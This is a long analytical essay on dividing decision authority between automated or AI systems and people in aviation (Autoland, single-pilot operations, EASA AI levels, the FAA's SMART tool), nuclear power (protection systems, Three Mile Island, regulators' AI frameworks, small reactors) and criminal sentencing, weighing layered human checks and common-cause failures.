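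Emergency Autoland, which the American company Garmin developed for small aircraft, can take control for the rest of the flight. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and stops the engine. The FAA first approved it in 2020.

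Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen lost cabin pressure and the system landed it near Denver. Early accounts described the pilots as incapacitated, because Autoland had broadcast an automated radio message to that effect. According to the operator, both pilots were conscious and had put on oxygen masks. The system had started by itself, and they chose to leave it on because of icing, mountains, cloud and the unknown cause of the pressure loss. They also had to consider that they couldn't keep some of its functions and fly the rest themselves.

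Garmin designed Autoland to take over when the only person left to land the plane is a passenger who can't fly. Even if it failed in one landing out of 20, it would save most of those people, whereas the same failure rate on routine flights would end airline travel. In the King Air landing, by contrast, two qualified pilots could have taken over but judged that Autoland was the safer choice. They may well have been right, but we can't tell from one landing how Autoland generally compares with two healthy pilots.

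### Flying with one pilot at the controls

If an aircraft can land itself, airlines can reasonably ask whether they need two pilots in the cockpit throughout a long flight. Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault have explored "extended minimum crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. A long flight that now carries three or four pilots might then need only two.

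EASA commissioned a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study the risks of leaving one pilot alone at the controls. The researchers identified the hazards, looked for measures that could reduce them, and asked whether the result would be as safe as having two pilots. They concluded in 2025 that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate equal safety with current cockpits.

Fatigue was one reason. A pilot alone on a quiet night flight has no one to talk to and may grow drowsy. A colleague woken in an emergency needs time to think clearly again, because the effects of waking, known as sleep inertia, can last many minutes. On Air France 447, the captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected. He returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half later, but could not work out what was happening in the three minutes left before the crash.

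Incapacitation is rarer but more serious, because an aircraft would need a reliable way to detect that its only active pilot had collapsed. In February 2024, the captain of a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville left the cockpit to use the toilet, and the co-pilot lost consciousness, which the autopilot could not detect. According to Spain's investigators, the autopilot kept the Airbus A321 flying for about ten minutes with nobody in control, until the co-pilot recovered enough to open the door.

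The third problem was cross-checking. A lone pilot who enters the wrong height or misreads a fuel figure has nobody to notice the mistake. Software could catch some of these errors, such as a height that differs from the controller's instruction. It would be less able to detect that a pilot had misunderstood the situation, and if it relied on the same faulty instruments as the pilot, it might make the same error.

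Pilots' unions in Europe, which had campaigned against the idea under the slogan "One Means None", welcomed the result. The unions want to keep jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft that cost less to crew, but the hazards are real regardless of these interests. The study's conclusion concerned existing cockpits, so the manufacturers' case now depends on better ones. Airbus has already tested equipment on an A350 that can divert and land the aircraft if the crew can't. Such equipment could also make flights with two pilots safer, and EASA is now looking at "smart cockpits" that might do this.

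### EASA's levels and the assurance of trained models

Almost all the machines in these cases follow fixed rules. EASA is now trying to decide how much authority a trained model may have, and what evidence to require first. It uses three main levels of AI, each divided in two. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the second issue of its concept paper, covers Level 1 (assistance) and Level 2 (human-AI teaming).

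| Sublevel | What the AI system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what a person can perceive | Marks the runway in a camera image |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Suggests which airport to divert to |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out assigned tasks towards the person's goal | Flies the diversion that the pilot has chosen |
| 2B, collaboration | Shares the goal, discusses options and can take some decisions itself | Proposes a different airport and explains why the first is a poor choice |
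| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Flies the aircraft while someone on the ground stands by |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Lands the aircraft after losing contact with the ground |

Responsibility is probably hardest to assign at 2B. In a 2A system, the pilot sets the goal and can judge whether the machine is working toward it, but at 2B the pilot and the machine may change the plan together, and each needs a correct picture of what information the other has. The guidance uses an imagined AI teammate called Proxima to work through such problems.

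For trained models, EASA proposes a process called learning assurance, in which the developer has to account for the training data as well as the code. For a model that recognises runways, the developer first defines the conditions in which it may operate, such as daylight, paved runways and visibility above a certain distance. The developer then shows that the training images are correctly labelled and cover all those conditions. After training, the developer tests the model on images not used in training, then again on the aircraft's own computer, because converting a model for different hardware can change its outputs.

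This process makes gaps easier to find, but only in the conditions that someone listed. If nobody thought of a runway partly covered by volcanic ash, both the data and the tests may lack such images. EASA lists ruling out "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges, and reports that some developers are returning to AI that uses explicit knowledge and logic because of aviation's high safety standards.

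In November 2025, EASA turned part of this guidance into its first formal proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07. The proposal covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 and is meant to match the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It is part of a rulemaking task that EASA said would produce general rules and accepted ways of complying with them, fitted to each part of aviation. The agency took comments until February 2026.

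In June, EASA (2026) followed with a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which added Level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit rules). Comments closed on 12 August 2026. Neither document is itself binding, but manufacturers can use the concept paper to prepare applications before formal rules exist.

Pilots have a strong reason to object to systems they can't understand. After the Lion Air crash, American pilots' unions complained that Boeing hadn't told their members about MCAS, software that could move the tail of the aircraft they were flying. Boeing could have explained MCAS in a paragraph. Nobody can explain a large neural network that briefly, yet the captain would still be responsible for a flight that relied on one.

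EASA requires explanations that suit the user and the situation. A pilot on final approach might see only that the model has low confidence about the runway, while an investigator would get detailed records. These explanations should help, but in the experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled, explanations did not significantly improve the joint performance of people and AI. A pilot probably gains more from having an independent instrument to check the model against and knowing exactly when to stop trusting the model.

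### SMART and the traffic two hours ahead

SMART, the FAA's traffic-planning tool, now affects more American flights than any other AI system, though it works far from the aircraft's controls. It is part of a 12-year, $875 million contract that the agency awarded in June 2026 to the startup Air Space Intelligence, which had already built a similar tool for airlines. Rose (2026) reported in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* that Alaska Airlines has used that earlier tool since 2021 to suggest routes, and that its dispatchers still choose them.

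SMART predicts where traffic will exceed what an airport or a piece of airspace can handle, using about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announcement, SMART and the related traffic software can identify delays and spare airspace days, weeks or months ahead. The "conflicts" SMART looks for are mostly scheduling clashes, such as too many flights due in one place at once. Controllers are still responsible for keeping individual aircraft apart.

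The FAA started using SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at three airports around Washington. Specialists there study its output and send recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities concerned. Local managers decide whether to act on them (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). A recommendation therefore passes through three groups of people before it affects a flight, and controllers and pilots can still refuse a dangerous route.

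On 10 November, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic. It reported that the tool had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. These savings are useful, but they are evidence of efficiency, not safety. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a safety problem, the 3/*n* rule would support only the claim that fewer than one in 60 reroutes does.

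In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the first trial until it answered questions about safety testing, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. The nationwide expansion came 50 days after the launch. Ryan (2026) notes in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* that the FAA's announcement did not address the questions about testing and training, and that House Democrats were still asking for details two weeks later.

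Another group of House Democrats asked Congress's audit office to examine the software. In a letter, they objected that front-line safety staff had "little to no input" into its development, and worried that it might invent safety-critical information or interfere with controllers' decisions (ABC News, *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system*, 2026). Don Beyer, a sceptic in Congress, said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries (Graham, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026). Other critics doubt that SMART will solve the larger problems of air traffic control (Rose, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026).

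The fear of invented information is hard to assess without knowing what kinds of models SMART uses. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has said that the department's tools differ from the most advanced general-purpose models. The complaint about testing and training is stronger, because managers can check a recommendation only if they know which factors SMART uses and where it tends to go wrong.

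### A new layer or a new common cause

Suppose SMART predicts that in two hours thunderstorms will force too many flights into one corridor, and managers hold some of them on the ground. Controllers then have fewer aircraft to separate, and TCAS is less likely to be needed. In the nuclear industry's terms, this is the first level of defence, which prevents problems from arising. Two hours is also long enough for a person to check the advice, and for new weather reports to show if the forecast was wrong.

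SMART is fairly independent of the layers that come after it. Duffy said SMART has no connection to the two systems controllers use to track aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). If SMART fails, controllers should still see the traffic on their screens.

But checks that look separate can fail together if they share equipment. On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a flood of messages on the FAA's communications network disrupted radar and radio signals at 17 of the 22 centres. *FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026) reports that controllers had trouble with both their primary and backup lines. The FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Officials found no sign that SMART was involved.

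L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reported that the FAA's public account still listed the root cause as under investigation at the start of December. Officials said that technicians had installed the same devices at least 68 times without problems, although one in Texas had also malfunctioned. Even 68 successes in a row would rule out only a failure rate above about 4%. The outage was less dangerous than it might have been because the FAA never completely lost radar or communications, and people could reduce traffic by keeping aircraft on the ground.

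SMART could create a different common cause of error, in the planning itself. Before it, each centre judged its own traffic and airlines made their own forecasts. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* fact sheet says these different data sources lead to delays, and offers everyone a single shared picture. That should remove many needless disagreements, but it will also remove some useful ones, such as an airline dispatcher noticing that the FAA has underestimated a storm. Delta and United also use the same company's software, so their forecasts may contain some of the same mistakes.

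Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 22 centres has a 1% chance of badly overestimating its capacity on a given afternoon. If their mistakes are independent, five or more centres will make one at the same time on about two afternoons in a million. If a tenth of the mistakes instead come from a shared forecast that misleads every centre, the figure rises to about one afternoon in a thousand.

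An overloaded centre need not lead to a collision, since controllers can slow traffic or refuse more of it. For now I would count SMART as a new layer, and a fairly safe one, as long as centres keep their own estimates of how much traffic they can handle and the FAA records how often managers reject the advice and who turns out to be right. The risk would grow if the FAA used SMART's forecasts to justify thinner staffing. A centre that sent controllers home because a quiet afternoon was forecast would be short of people if the forecast was wrong.

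## How authority is divided in nuclear power

In a nuclear plant, a fixed-rule protection system triggers an emergency shutdown without waiting for a person to decide, and the operators usually don't have to do anything for some time afterwards. This complicates the case for keeping human judgement in safety-critical decisions. Engineers stopped relying on people to start emergency shutdowns decades ago because people can be too slow or can misunderstand what is happening, and supporters of AI give the same reasons today.

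### Automatic shutdown and time to think

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. To shut down the reactor, the protection system cuts the current. The rods then fall into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. A power cut also shuts down the reactor, because it releases the rods.

A typical protection system measures each important variable, such as coolant pressure, through four separate channels and acts when at least two of them pass the limit. A single faulty channel can therefore neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. If each channel independently fails to respond with probability *q*, the probability that three or more fail together and block the shutdown is

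4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴

With *q* at one in 100, this is about four in a million. But if 5% of failures have a common cause that disables all four channels, that cause alone blocks the shutdown about 500 times in a million. Designers therefore also make the system respond to different variables. A broken pipe, for example, lowers the pressure in the cooling circuit and raises it in the containment building.

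Operators can shut down the reactor by hand whenever they are worried, but stopping an automatic shutdown is much harder. The IAEA's design requirements require the protection system to prevent operator actions that would defeat it, while leaving operators free to take correct action in an accident. This difference makes sense because an unnecessary shutdown mainly costs money, while a missed one can destroy the core.

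Under the same requirements, operators should not have to act for a justified period after an accident begins. Engineers call this the grace period, and many designs, particularly in Europe, allow 30 minutes. Pumps start and valves open automatically while the crew works out what has gone wrong. The crew may act sooner, but the safety case can't depend on their doing so. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to stay cool for 72 hours without operator action.

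### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators believed the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open.

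Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor, as they should have. But steam forming elsewhere in the cooling circuit was pushing water into the pressuriser, a tank connected to the circuit, and the water level in the tank was rising. The operators had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, and no instrument showed them the water level in the core. They concluded that the reactor had too much water, turned off one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the rest. Over the next few hours, about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and later studies found no clear effect on people's health.

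A presidential commission concluded that year that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also blamed their training, their procedures and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote a warning about the Davis-Besse incident, but it never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

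People had overridden a layer that was working, but more than two hours into the accident, a supervisor who had arrived for the next shift ended the leak. He suspected the relief valve and told the crew to close a backup valve behind it. He had not spent those hours believing the reactor had too much water, which probably made him a more independent check than the people already in the room.

Afterwards, the NRC required each shift to have an engineer available as an adviser. The industry also rewrote its emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as temperature and pressure, without first identifying the accident. Operators may still reduce emergency cooling, but only when several specified readings show that the reactor has enough water.

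### What operators still do

Much of an operator's work in an accident begins after the automatic systems have started. The operator has to find any leak, check whether the equipment is working, and decide what to do if it isn't.

Diagnosis is difficult even for experienced crews. In a large study at Norway's Halden simulator in the 2000s, 14 crews of licensed operators had to find and isolate a steam generator with a broken tube. In the ordinary version, 13 crews did so within the researchers' 20-minute limit. In a harder version, a broken steam pipe hid the leak and the usual radiation readings were missing. Only seven crews met its 25-minute limit.

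AI support might help the slower crews, but it is more important to test how crews respond when the AI confidently names the wrong steam generator. That test would need many crews. If all 14 rejected a planted wrong diagnosis, researchers could conclude, at 95% confidence, only that crews accept fewer than about 19% of such errors. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 trials in which crews rejected every wrong diagnosis, and this would require a lot of simulator time from licensed operators.

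People are hardest to replace when no one has planned for the situation. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the pumps that cooled three of the four reactors at Fukushima Daini, near Fukushima Daiichi, where reactor cores melted. About 200 workers laid nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in roughly a day to bring power to the pumps. The managers changed their plan partway through because a different reactor had become the most urgent. None of the four reactors melted down. An AI system might have suggested a good route for the cable, but the plant would still have needed people who knew the site and could lay the cable.

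### How regulators sort AI systems

Nuclear regulators are now considering where AI could fit between automatic protection and the crew. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which ONR and the NRC wrote with Canada's regulator, the CNSC, sorts systems by how much harm a failure could do and how autonomous the AI is. The examples in the top row here are illustrative.

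| | People can check the output before it takes effect | People have little or no time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Searching old maintenance reports | Sorting routine inspection photographs |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Helping to design or maintain a safety system | Running a control or protection algorithm |

In the bottom left, there is time to check the AI's output, but that helps only if someone does so, so the regulators expect a robust process for verifying it. In the bottom right, either the AI must work or a more robust system must limit the damage when it fails.

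The regulators point out that no method exists for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail. This is a serious obstacle because the industry adds up failure probabilities to show that a plant meets its targets. They suggest relying on the design around the AI instead, for example by using conventional equipment to keep the AI's outputs within a safe range. They also recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, which will often mean not using AI.

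A system in the top row can still affect safety indirectly. In the regulators' example, an AI studies maintenance data from the turbine and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop can force the reactor to shut down. Suppose shutdowns rise from one every two years to one a year, and the protection system fails to shut the reactor down once in 10,000 demands. The expected time between such failures falls from 20,000 years to 10,000, even though the protection system is unchanged.

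### The British reports and their route map

ONR commissioned two reports on AI from the safety consultancy Adelard. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) distinguishes between AI that provides information, AI that gives advice, AI with limited control (such as adjusting one valve within fixed limits), and AI with full autonomy over several connected systems. Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone could build enough confidence in the AI component by itself, so a company would have to justify the whole system around it.

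The company could make the case for the AI's safety by showing that the plant can tolerate any output the AI might produce, that other equipment or people will stop a dangerous one, or that the AI prevents more risk than it adds. The first argument suits AI with tightly limited outputs. But Adelard notes that even a random number generator would be safe within tight enough limits, so the company must also show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller.

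To stop dangerous outputs, a company can monitor the AI's inputs, internal state and outputs. But normal inputs are often hard to define, and Adelard warns against treating a model's own confidence score as a probability. Output limits are more dependable, though very strict ones remove the flexibility that made AI attractive.

Adelard argues that how much human oversight a system needs depends on how critical its function is, how much autonomy it has, and how well its interface lets people investigate its behaviour. For nuclear uses, Adelard thinks the most realistic arrangement is for people to approve all decisions, or at least the key ones. It also notes that a company may want AI to process more work or to employ less skilled, cheaper staff, but those staff may lack the time or knowledge to notice when the AI is wrong, especially when it leaves information out.

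Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates the relative risk of information and advice as low, limited control as medium and full autonomy as high. The light at Three Mile Island controlled nothing and still misled the crew, which is a good reason to be careful with the low ratings. Adelard recognises that advice can be high-risk if it misleads operators about a critical decision, so it also rates systems by whether anyone would notice a failure. For a safety-critical function, the rating is medium if failures are easy to detect and high if they produce wrong but plausible output.

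The route map groups possible uses into four categories, and Adelard recommends deploying the simpler and less critical systems first.

| Category | What limits the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | The AI cannot directly affect safety functions | Predicting which parts need maintenance; a chat assistant |
| Some safety risk, easy to limit | Conventional equipment restricts the AI and detects most of its failures | An AI that can trigger a shutdown, with a conventional system or operator as backup |
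| Some safety risk, hard to limit | The consequences of failure are tolerable | A neural network whose decisions a simpler model can veto |
| Safety-critical | Strict limits on the design and use of the AI, and benefits that justify the remaining risk | AI under effective human supervision |

Nuclear plants already make it easier to start a shutdown than to block one, and an AI shutdown function fits that design. If the AI can only trigger additional shutdowns, and can't block one or turn off cooling, it can't repeat the mistake at Three Mile Island, where operators cut back emergency cooling. It may still shut down the reactor too often, and a company might be tempted to weaken the conventional shutdown system because the AI seems to work so well.

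The nuclear industry is still at the beginning of a phase in which researchers identify the gaps. Adelard expects AI to be used first in low-integrity applications, during a later phase lasting one to five years, and then in control rooms, during a phase of three to ten years. These timings are rough because, according to Adelard, the pace will depend on how much the industry wants AI.

### A mock safety case

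*International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes an exercise run by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a body within the OECD. Regulators, plant operators and technology developers considered an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. The organisers wanted to find disagreements before a company asked for permission to use a real system.

Over two workshops, the participants wrote and examined a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards against the misuse of nuclear material, and environmental protection. They thought the AI could detect problems earlier and reduce costs. They also wanted independent checks on its data and tight limits to keep it from operating in conditions unlike those in its training. The group concluded that explanations of the AI's output would help but would not be enough where a mistake could seriously affect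 safety.

Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants discussed letting AI justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, and that this made them insist even more on diverse and redundant barriers. One possibility was to have fixed rules or a physics model confirm the AI's output. Their caution seems right, because the plant would give up some of its safety margin in exchange for a better monitor. If the monitor then missed an anomaly, the plant could be worse off than without the AI.

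The exercise did not settle how much risk may remain. The group recommended further work on using defence in depth to manage that risk. Because the case was hypothetical, the exercise produced no figures on how often such a system misses a real anomaly or raises a false alarm.

In the United States, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and concluded in October 2024 that they could generally accommodate AI, though clarification might help in some areas. The review did not approve any particular system, so a company that wanted to use a neural network in a protection system would still have to meet the existing requirements.

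### Document assistants and the route into safety work

The AI that American nuclear plants are adopting now mostly works with documents. *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* (Patel, 2026) describes the decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance that plants have accumulated. In 2026, Atomic Canyon launched an assistant for the whole US fleet, intended to find the one paragraph an engineer may need from this material.

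An assistant like this can't open a valve, but its mistakes can still affect plant equipment. Suppose an engineer asks how tightly to fasten the bolts on an emergency pump, and the assistant takes the answer from an old version of the manual. The engineer copies the figure into a work order, a technician follows it, and the pump passes a short test but fails months later in an emergency. Something similar happened at Three Mile Island without any AI. Someone had left two valves closed, probably after a routine test two days earlier, so the backup pumps sent no water to the steam generators for the first eight minutes of the accident.

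The number of such mistakes depends heavily on how well people check the assistant's answers. In a hypothetical example, staff at one plant ask 1,000 safety-related questions a year and the assistant gets 2% wrong. Reviewers who catch 95% of the 20 wrong answers let one through each year, but they would let ten through if they came to trust the assistant and caught only half.

A shared AI assistant could also become a common cause of failure. If engineers use the same wrong answer for both emergency pumps, having two pumps no longer helps much. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators warn that an AI system used at several sites could cause failures at all of them.

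A fairly simple protection is to use an assistant that only retrieves documents, which Adelard thinks is much easier to justify than one that summarises them. If the assistant shows the engineer the current official page, and plant rules require the work order to cite that page, an invented or outdated figure should be easier to catch. The engineer could still miss a second relevant page that the assistant failed to find.

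### Bye's boundary between online and offline AI

Andreas Bye, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, offers a useful way to decide which of these systems need the strictest checks. In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Bye asks whether a system is part of the control loop, the functions that directly influence the plant in real time. The loop includes the automatic controllers, the protection system and the operators. People usually have more time to check work outside it, such as maintenance planning and reviews of past incidents.

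Inside the loop, according to Bye, a trained controller that does one narrow job, such as keeping the water in a tank at the right level, might be acceptable if engineers restrict its inputs and outputs and a separate safety system backs it up. Bye does not think the safety systems themselves are ready for AI, since the industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital equipment there. A language model might help operators interpret many alarms at once, but its advice would need much more scrutiny than a document search would.

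Bye contrasts the 94% accuracy that may please a model's developers with failure rates of around one in a million in nuclear process control. By that standard, a model that is wrong 6% of the time fails about 60,000 times too often. The comparison is a little strict for a model whose advice someone else checks, but it shows how many errors the checker would have to catch.

The boundary depends on how people use a system, so a tool can cross it without a change to its software. If a plant approves an assistant for reviewing old incident reports and an operator then asks it what to do during an accident, the assistant has become part of the control loop. Bye argues that the plant should then treat it like any other control-room adviser. Approval should therefore cover only a particular use, and plants need a way to stop staff from quietly using the tool for anything else.

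Bye expects people to keep a role in safety because some of the designers' assumptions will always turn out to be wrong. This is a good reason to want someone who can respond to surprises, but it doesn't show that a person who has only watched screens for years could do so. Bye shares this worry and suggests what he calls a wild idea, that a language model could randomly mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert. This could be excellent practice on a simulator, but in a real control room an operator under pressure might follow the bad advice.

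### Small reactors with nobody on site

Some companies want to build very small reactors for remote towns, mines or military bases, where a full crew would be expensive. Purdue University nuclear engineer Stylianos Chatzidakis has suggested that staff in one distant control room could watch several reactors at once. These proposals rely on natural physical processes for much of what operators and pumps do at a large plant.

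A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, about 6% of its full thermal power at first and about 0.5% after a day. For a large reactor of 3,000 megawatts, 0.5% is 15 megawatts, enough to melt the core if cooling stops. For a 10-megawatt reactor, it is only 50 kilowatts, which the surrounding air or ground may be able to carry away without pumps. Many small designs also use fuel and coolant in which the chain reaction slows as the temperature rises.

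An experiment has shown that a reactor's power can fall safely without action by operators or an automatic shutdown system. In April 1986, engineers at the EBR-II reactor in Idaho turned off the main cooling pumps at full power and prevented the automatic shutdown. As the reactor heated up, the chain reaction died down, and the fuel was undamaged. In Canada, regulators have allowed SLOWPOKE-2 research reactors, which produce about 20 kilowatts of heat, to run unattended for limited periods.

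Passive safety can therefore replace the operator in the first hours of many accidents, and perhaps for much longer in a very small reactor. It is also highly independent of any AI that runs the plant, since a software error doesn't change how hot fuel behaves. An operator misled by a gauge can't switch off the physical processes it relies on, either. But someone still has to notice that snow has blocked an air vent, that a weld is cracking or that an intruder has cut the fence. Bye thinks a fully autonomous plant might be acceptable where the worst possible accident would do little harm, such as underground in a remote place, but expects ordinary plants to keep some human oversight.

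### What the Purdue test showed

In July 2026, researchers used AI to adjust the power of a working reactor from another state. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how they linked computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia to Purdue's PUR-1 research reactor in Indiana. They first used an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning. The system kept the power steady by moving an auxiliary rod, without anyone at the reactor having to move a control rod by hand.

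The AI controlled the auxiliary rod, not the reactor's main rods. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) explains that the auxiliary rod belongs to a separate test rig in the reactor pool and makes only small changes to the chain reaction. A one-way link lets data leave the reactor's own control system but prevents commands from coming back in. The protection system could still shut down the reactor whatever the AI did.

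This was a sensible first test. It showed that a trained model could make small adjustments to a real reactor over a long-distance connection, but not that it could start up a reactor, deal with a broken pump or run a plant unattended. PUR-1 produces only about 10 kilowatts and needs no cooling pumps. A commercial reactor under remote control would also have to accept at least some commands from outside, so it couldn't rely on the one-way link that protected PUR-1.

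In its announcement, the laboratory doesn't say how long the AI ran or whether it did better than the conventional control loop. The comparison matters because the conventional loop had already adjusted the power remotely. If both work equally well, the conventional loop is easier to justify because it is simpler.

A related Purdue project shows how designers might limit an AI with more authority. In slides from March, Chatzidakis (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules first narrow the actions that the AI may consider. A model then predicts the result of each remaining action, and the system rejects any predicted to break a safety limit and chooses the best of the rest. If a prediction is wrong, the fixed rules still work, but the safety-limit check may fail.

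### What the licensing rules now allow

American rules have begun to allow smaller crews. The NRC's new licensing framework for advanced reactors, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to slides from the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), an industry group. *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* explains that the framework allows reduced staffing and remote operation. Part 53 also introduces "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities, which do not rely on operator action for safety in an accident. These can use generally licensed operators, whom the NRC does not examine and license individually.

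Another proposal, Part 57, would go further for reactors of about 100 megawatts of electricity or less. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists support for autonomous operation among the proposal's features, and POWER magazine reports that one licensed operator might be able to oversee a fleet of reactors. The NRC published the proposal on 1 May and asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, 2026). The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the same executive order.

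That October rule lets companies use data from government demonstration reactors in their applications for commercial licences. More of this data will soon be available. In *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*, Patel (2026) reported in August that five reactors in a Department of Energy pilot programme had started a self-sustaining chain reaction. Even if all five ran for a year without a serious failure, the 3/*T* rule would show only that the rate of such failures was below 0.6 per reactor-year, so the case for leaving these reactors unattended will have to rest mainly on physics and on tests like the one at EBR-II.

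The fleet operator is a weaker check than a crew at each plant, especially when several reactors need help at once. One person may easily manage 20 reactors if unrelated faults occur a few times a year, but a storm, a cyberattack or a faulty software update could affect all 20 in the same hour. Companies could update the software one reactor at a time and keep extra operators on call. Regulators could also ask for a grace period long enough for one operator to deal with the whole fleet.

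## What counts as an error in sentencing, and who checks it

Some of the mistakes courts make are easy to prove, but people disagree about what would count as a mistake in the length of a sentence. Sentencing therefore has no failure rate in the sense that a pump or a flight computer has one. After engineers switched off the pumps at the EBR-II reactor, they could check that the fuel was undamaged, but nobody can check a four-year prison term in this way.

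### Several aims, only some of them predictions

English law lists five purposes of sentencing: punishment, reducing crime (including by deterrence), reform and rehabilitation, protecting the public, and reparation. Protecting the public depends on predicting what the offender will do if free. Deterrence and rehabilitation depend on predicting how people respond to punishment. But punishment depends on what the offender did and how much he was to blame, and no later event can prove a judgement about blame right or wrong.

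These aims can conflict. Suppose the man facing sentence for his third burglary is 19. Young people reoffend more often than older ones, so his age raises his predicted risk and favours a longer term. But many judges think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a man of 40, which favours a shorter term. If a judge gives him a shorter term than his risk score seems to justify, she may have misjudged the risk, or she may have judged it correctly and given more weight to his youth.

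Lawyers can prove some sentencing errors from documents, such as a sentence above the legal maximum or reliance on a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name. Later events sometimes reveal a bad prediction, and most research on algorithms in criminal justice concerns predictions. But if a sentence seems out of proportion to the crime, a reviewer can only compare it with other sentences and examine the reasons for it.

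### Pretrial release, sentencing and parole

Public debate about "AI judges" often treats three different decisions as one.

| | Pretrial release | Sentencing | Parole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge or magistrate, soon after arrest | A judge, after conviction | Usually a board, after part of the prison term |
| Main question | Will the defendant return to court and stay out of trouble until then? | What does the offender deserve, and what would protect the public? | Is it safe to release this prisoner now? |
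| Role of prediction | Large, especially where the law limits judges to these risks | One consideration among several | Large, though boards may also consider the crime |
| What nobody can observe | What jailed defendants would have done if released | What prisoners would have done under another sentence, and whether the term was just | What prisoners refused parole would have done outside |

Pretrial release gives researchers the cleanest test, so many of the best studies concern bail. Their results probably apply better to parole than to sentencing.

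### The layers around a sentence

Before a judge passes sentence, lawyers for each side argue about the facts and the punishment, and a probation officer often reports on the offender's history. Guidelines then narrow the judge's choice of sentence. English courts must follow them unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice, while the American federal guidelines have been advisory since 2005. The judge gives reasons, which a higher court can review. Where parole exists, a board may release the prisoner early.

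These layers are not fully independent. If the probation report wrongly lists a conviction for violence and nobody notices, the mistake can affect the guideline range, the judge's view of how dangerous the defendant is and, years later, the parole board's decision. In the United States, most convictions follow guilty pleas, and in many plea agreements the defendant gives up most of the right to appeal, which largely removes that layer.

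Appeal courts mostly look for sentences that are plainly unreasonable or excessive rather than asking what they would have chosen themselves, so a term that is a year too long will often stand. They also examine one case at a time, which makes it hard to see that another judge would have given half as much. Parole can shorten the time a prisoner serves, but the board mainly considers whether he is safe to release, and a prisoner whose sentence was unjust may still look dangerous.

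### Outcomes that nobody can observe

The selective labels problem arises because the decision researchers want to evaluate also determines which outcomes they can see. They can't simply assume that a jailed defendant would have behaved like a released one of the same age and record, because the judge may have jailed him for something not recorded in the data, such as a threat he made in court.

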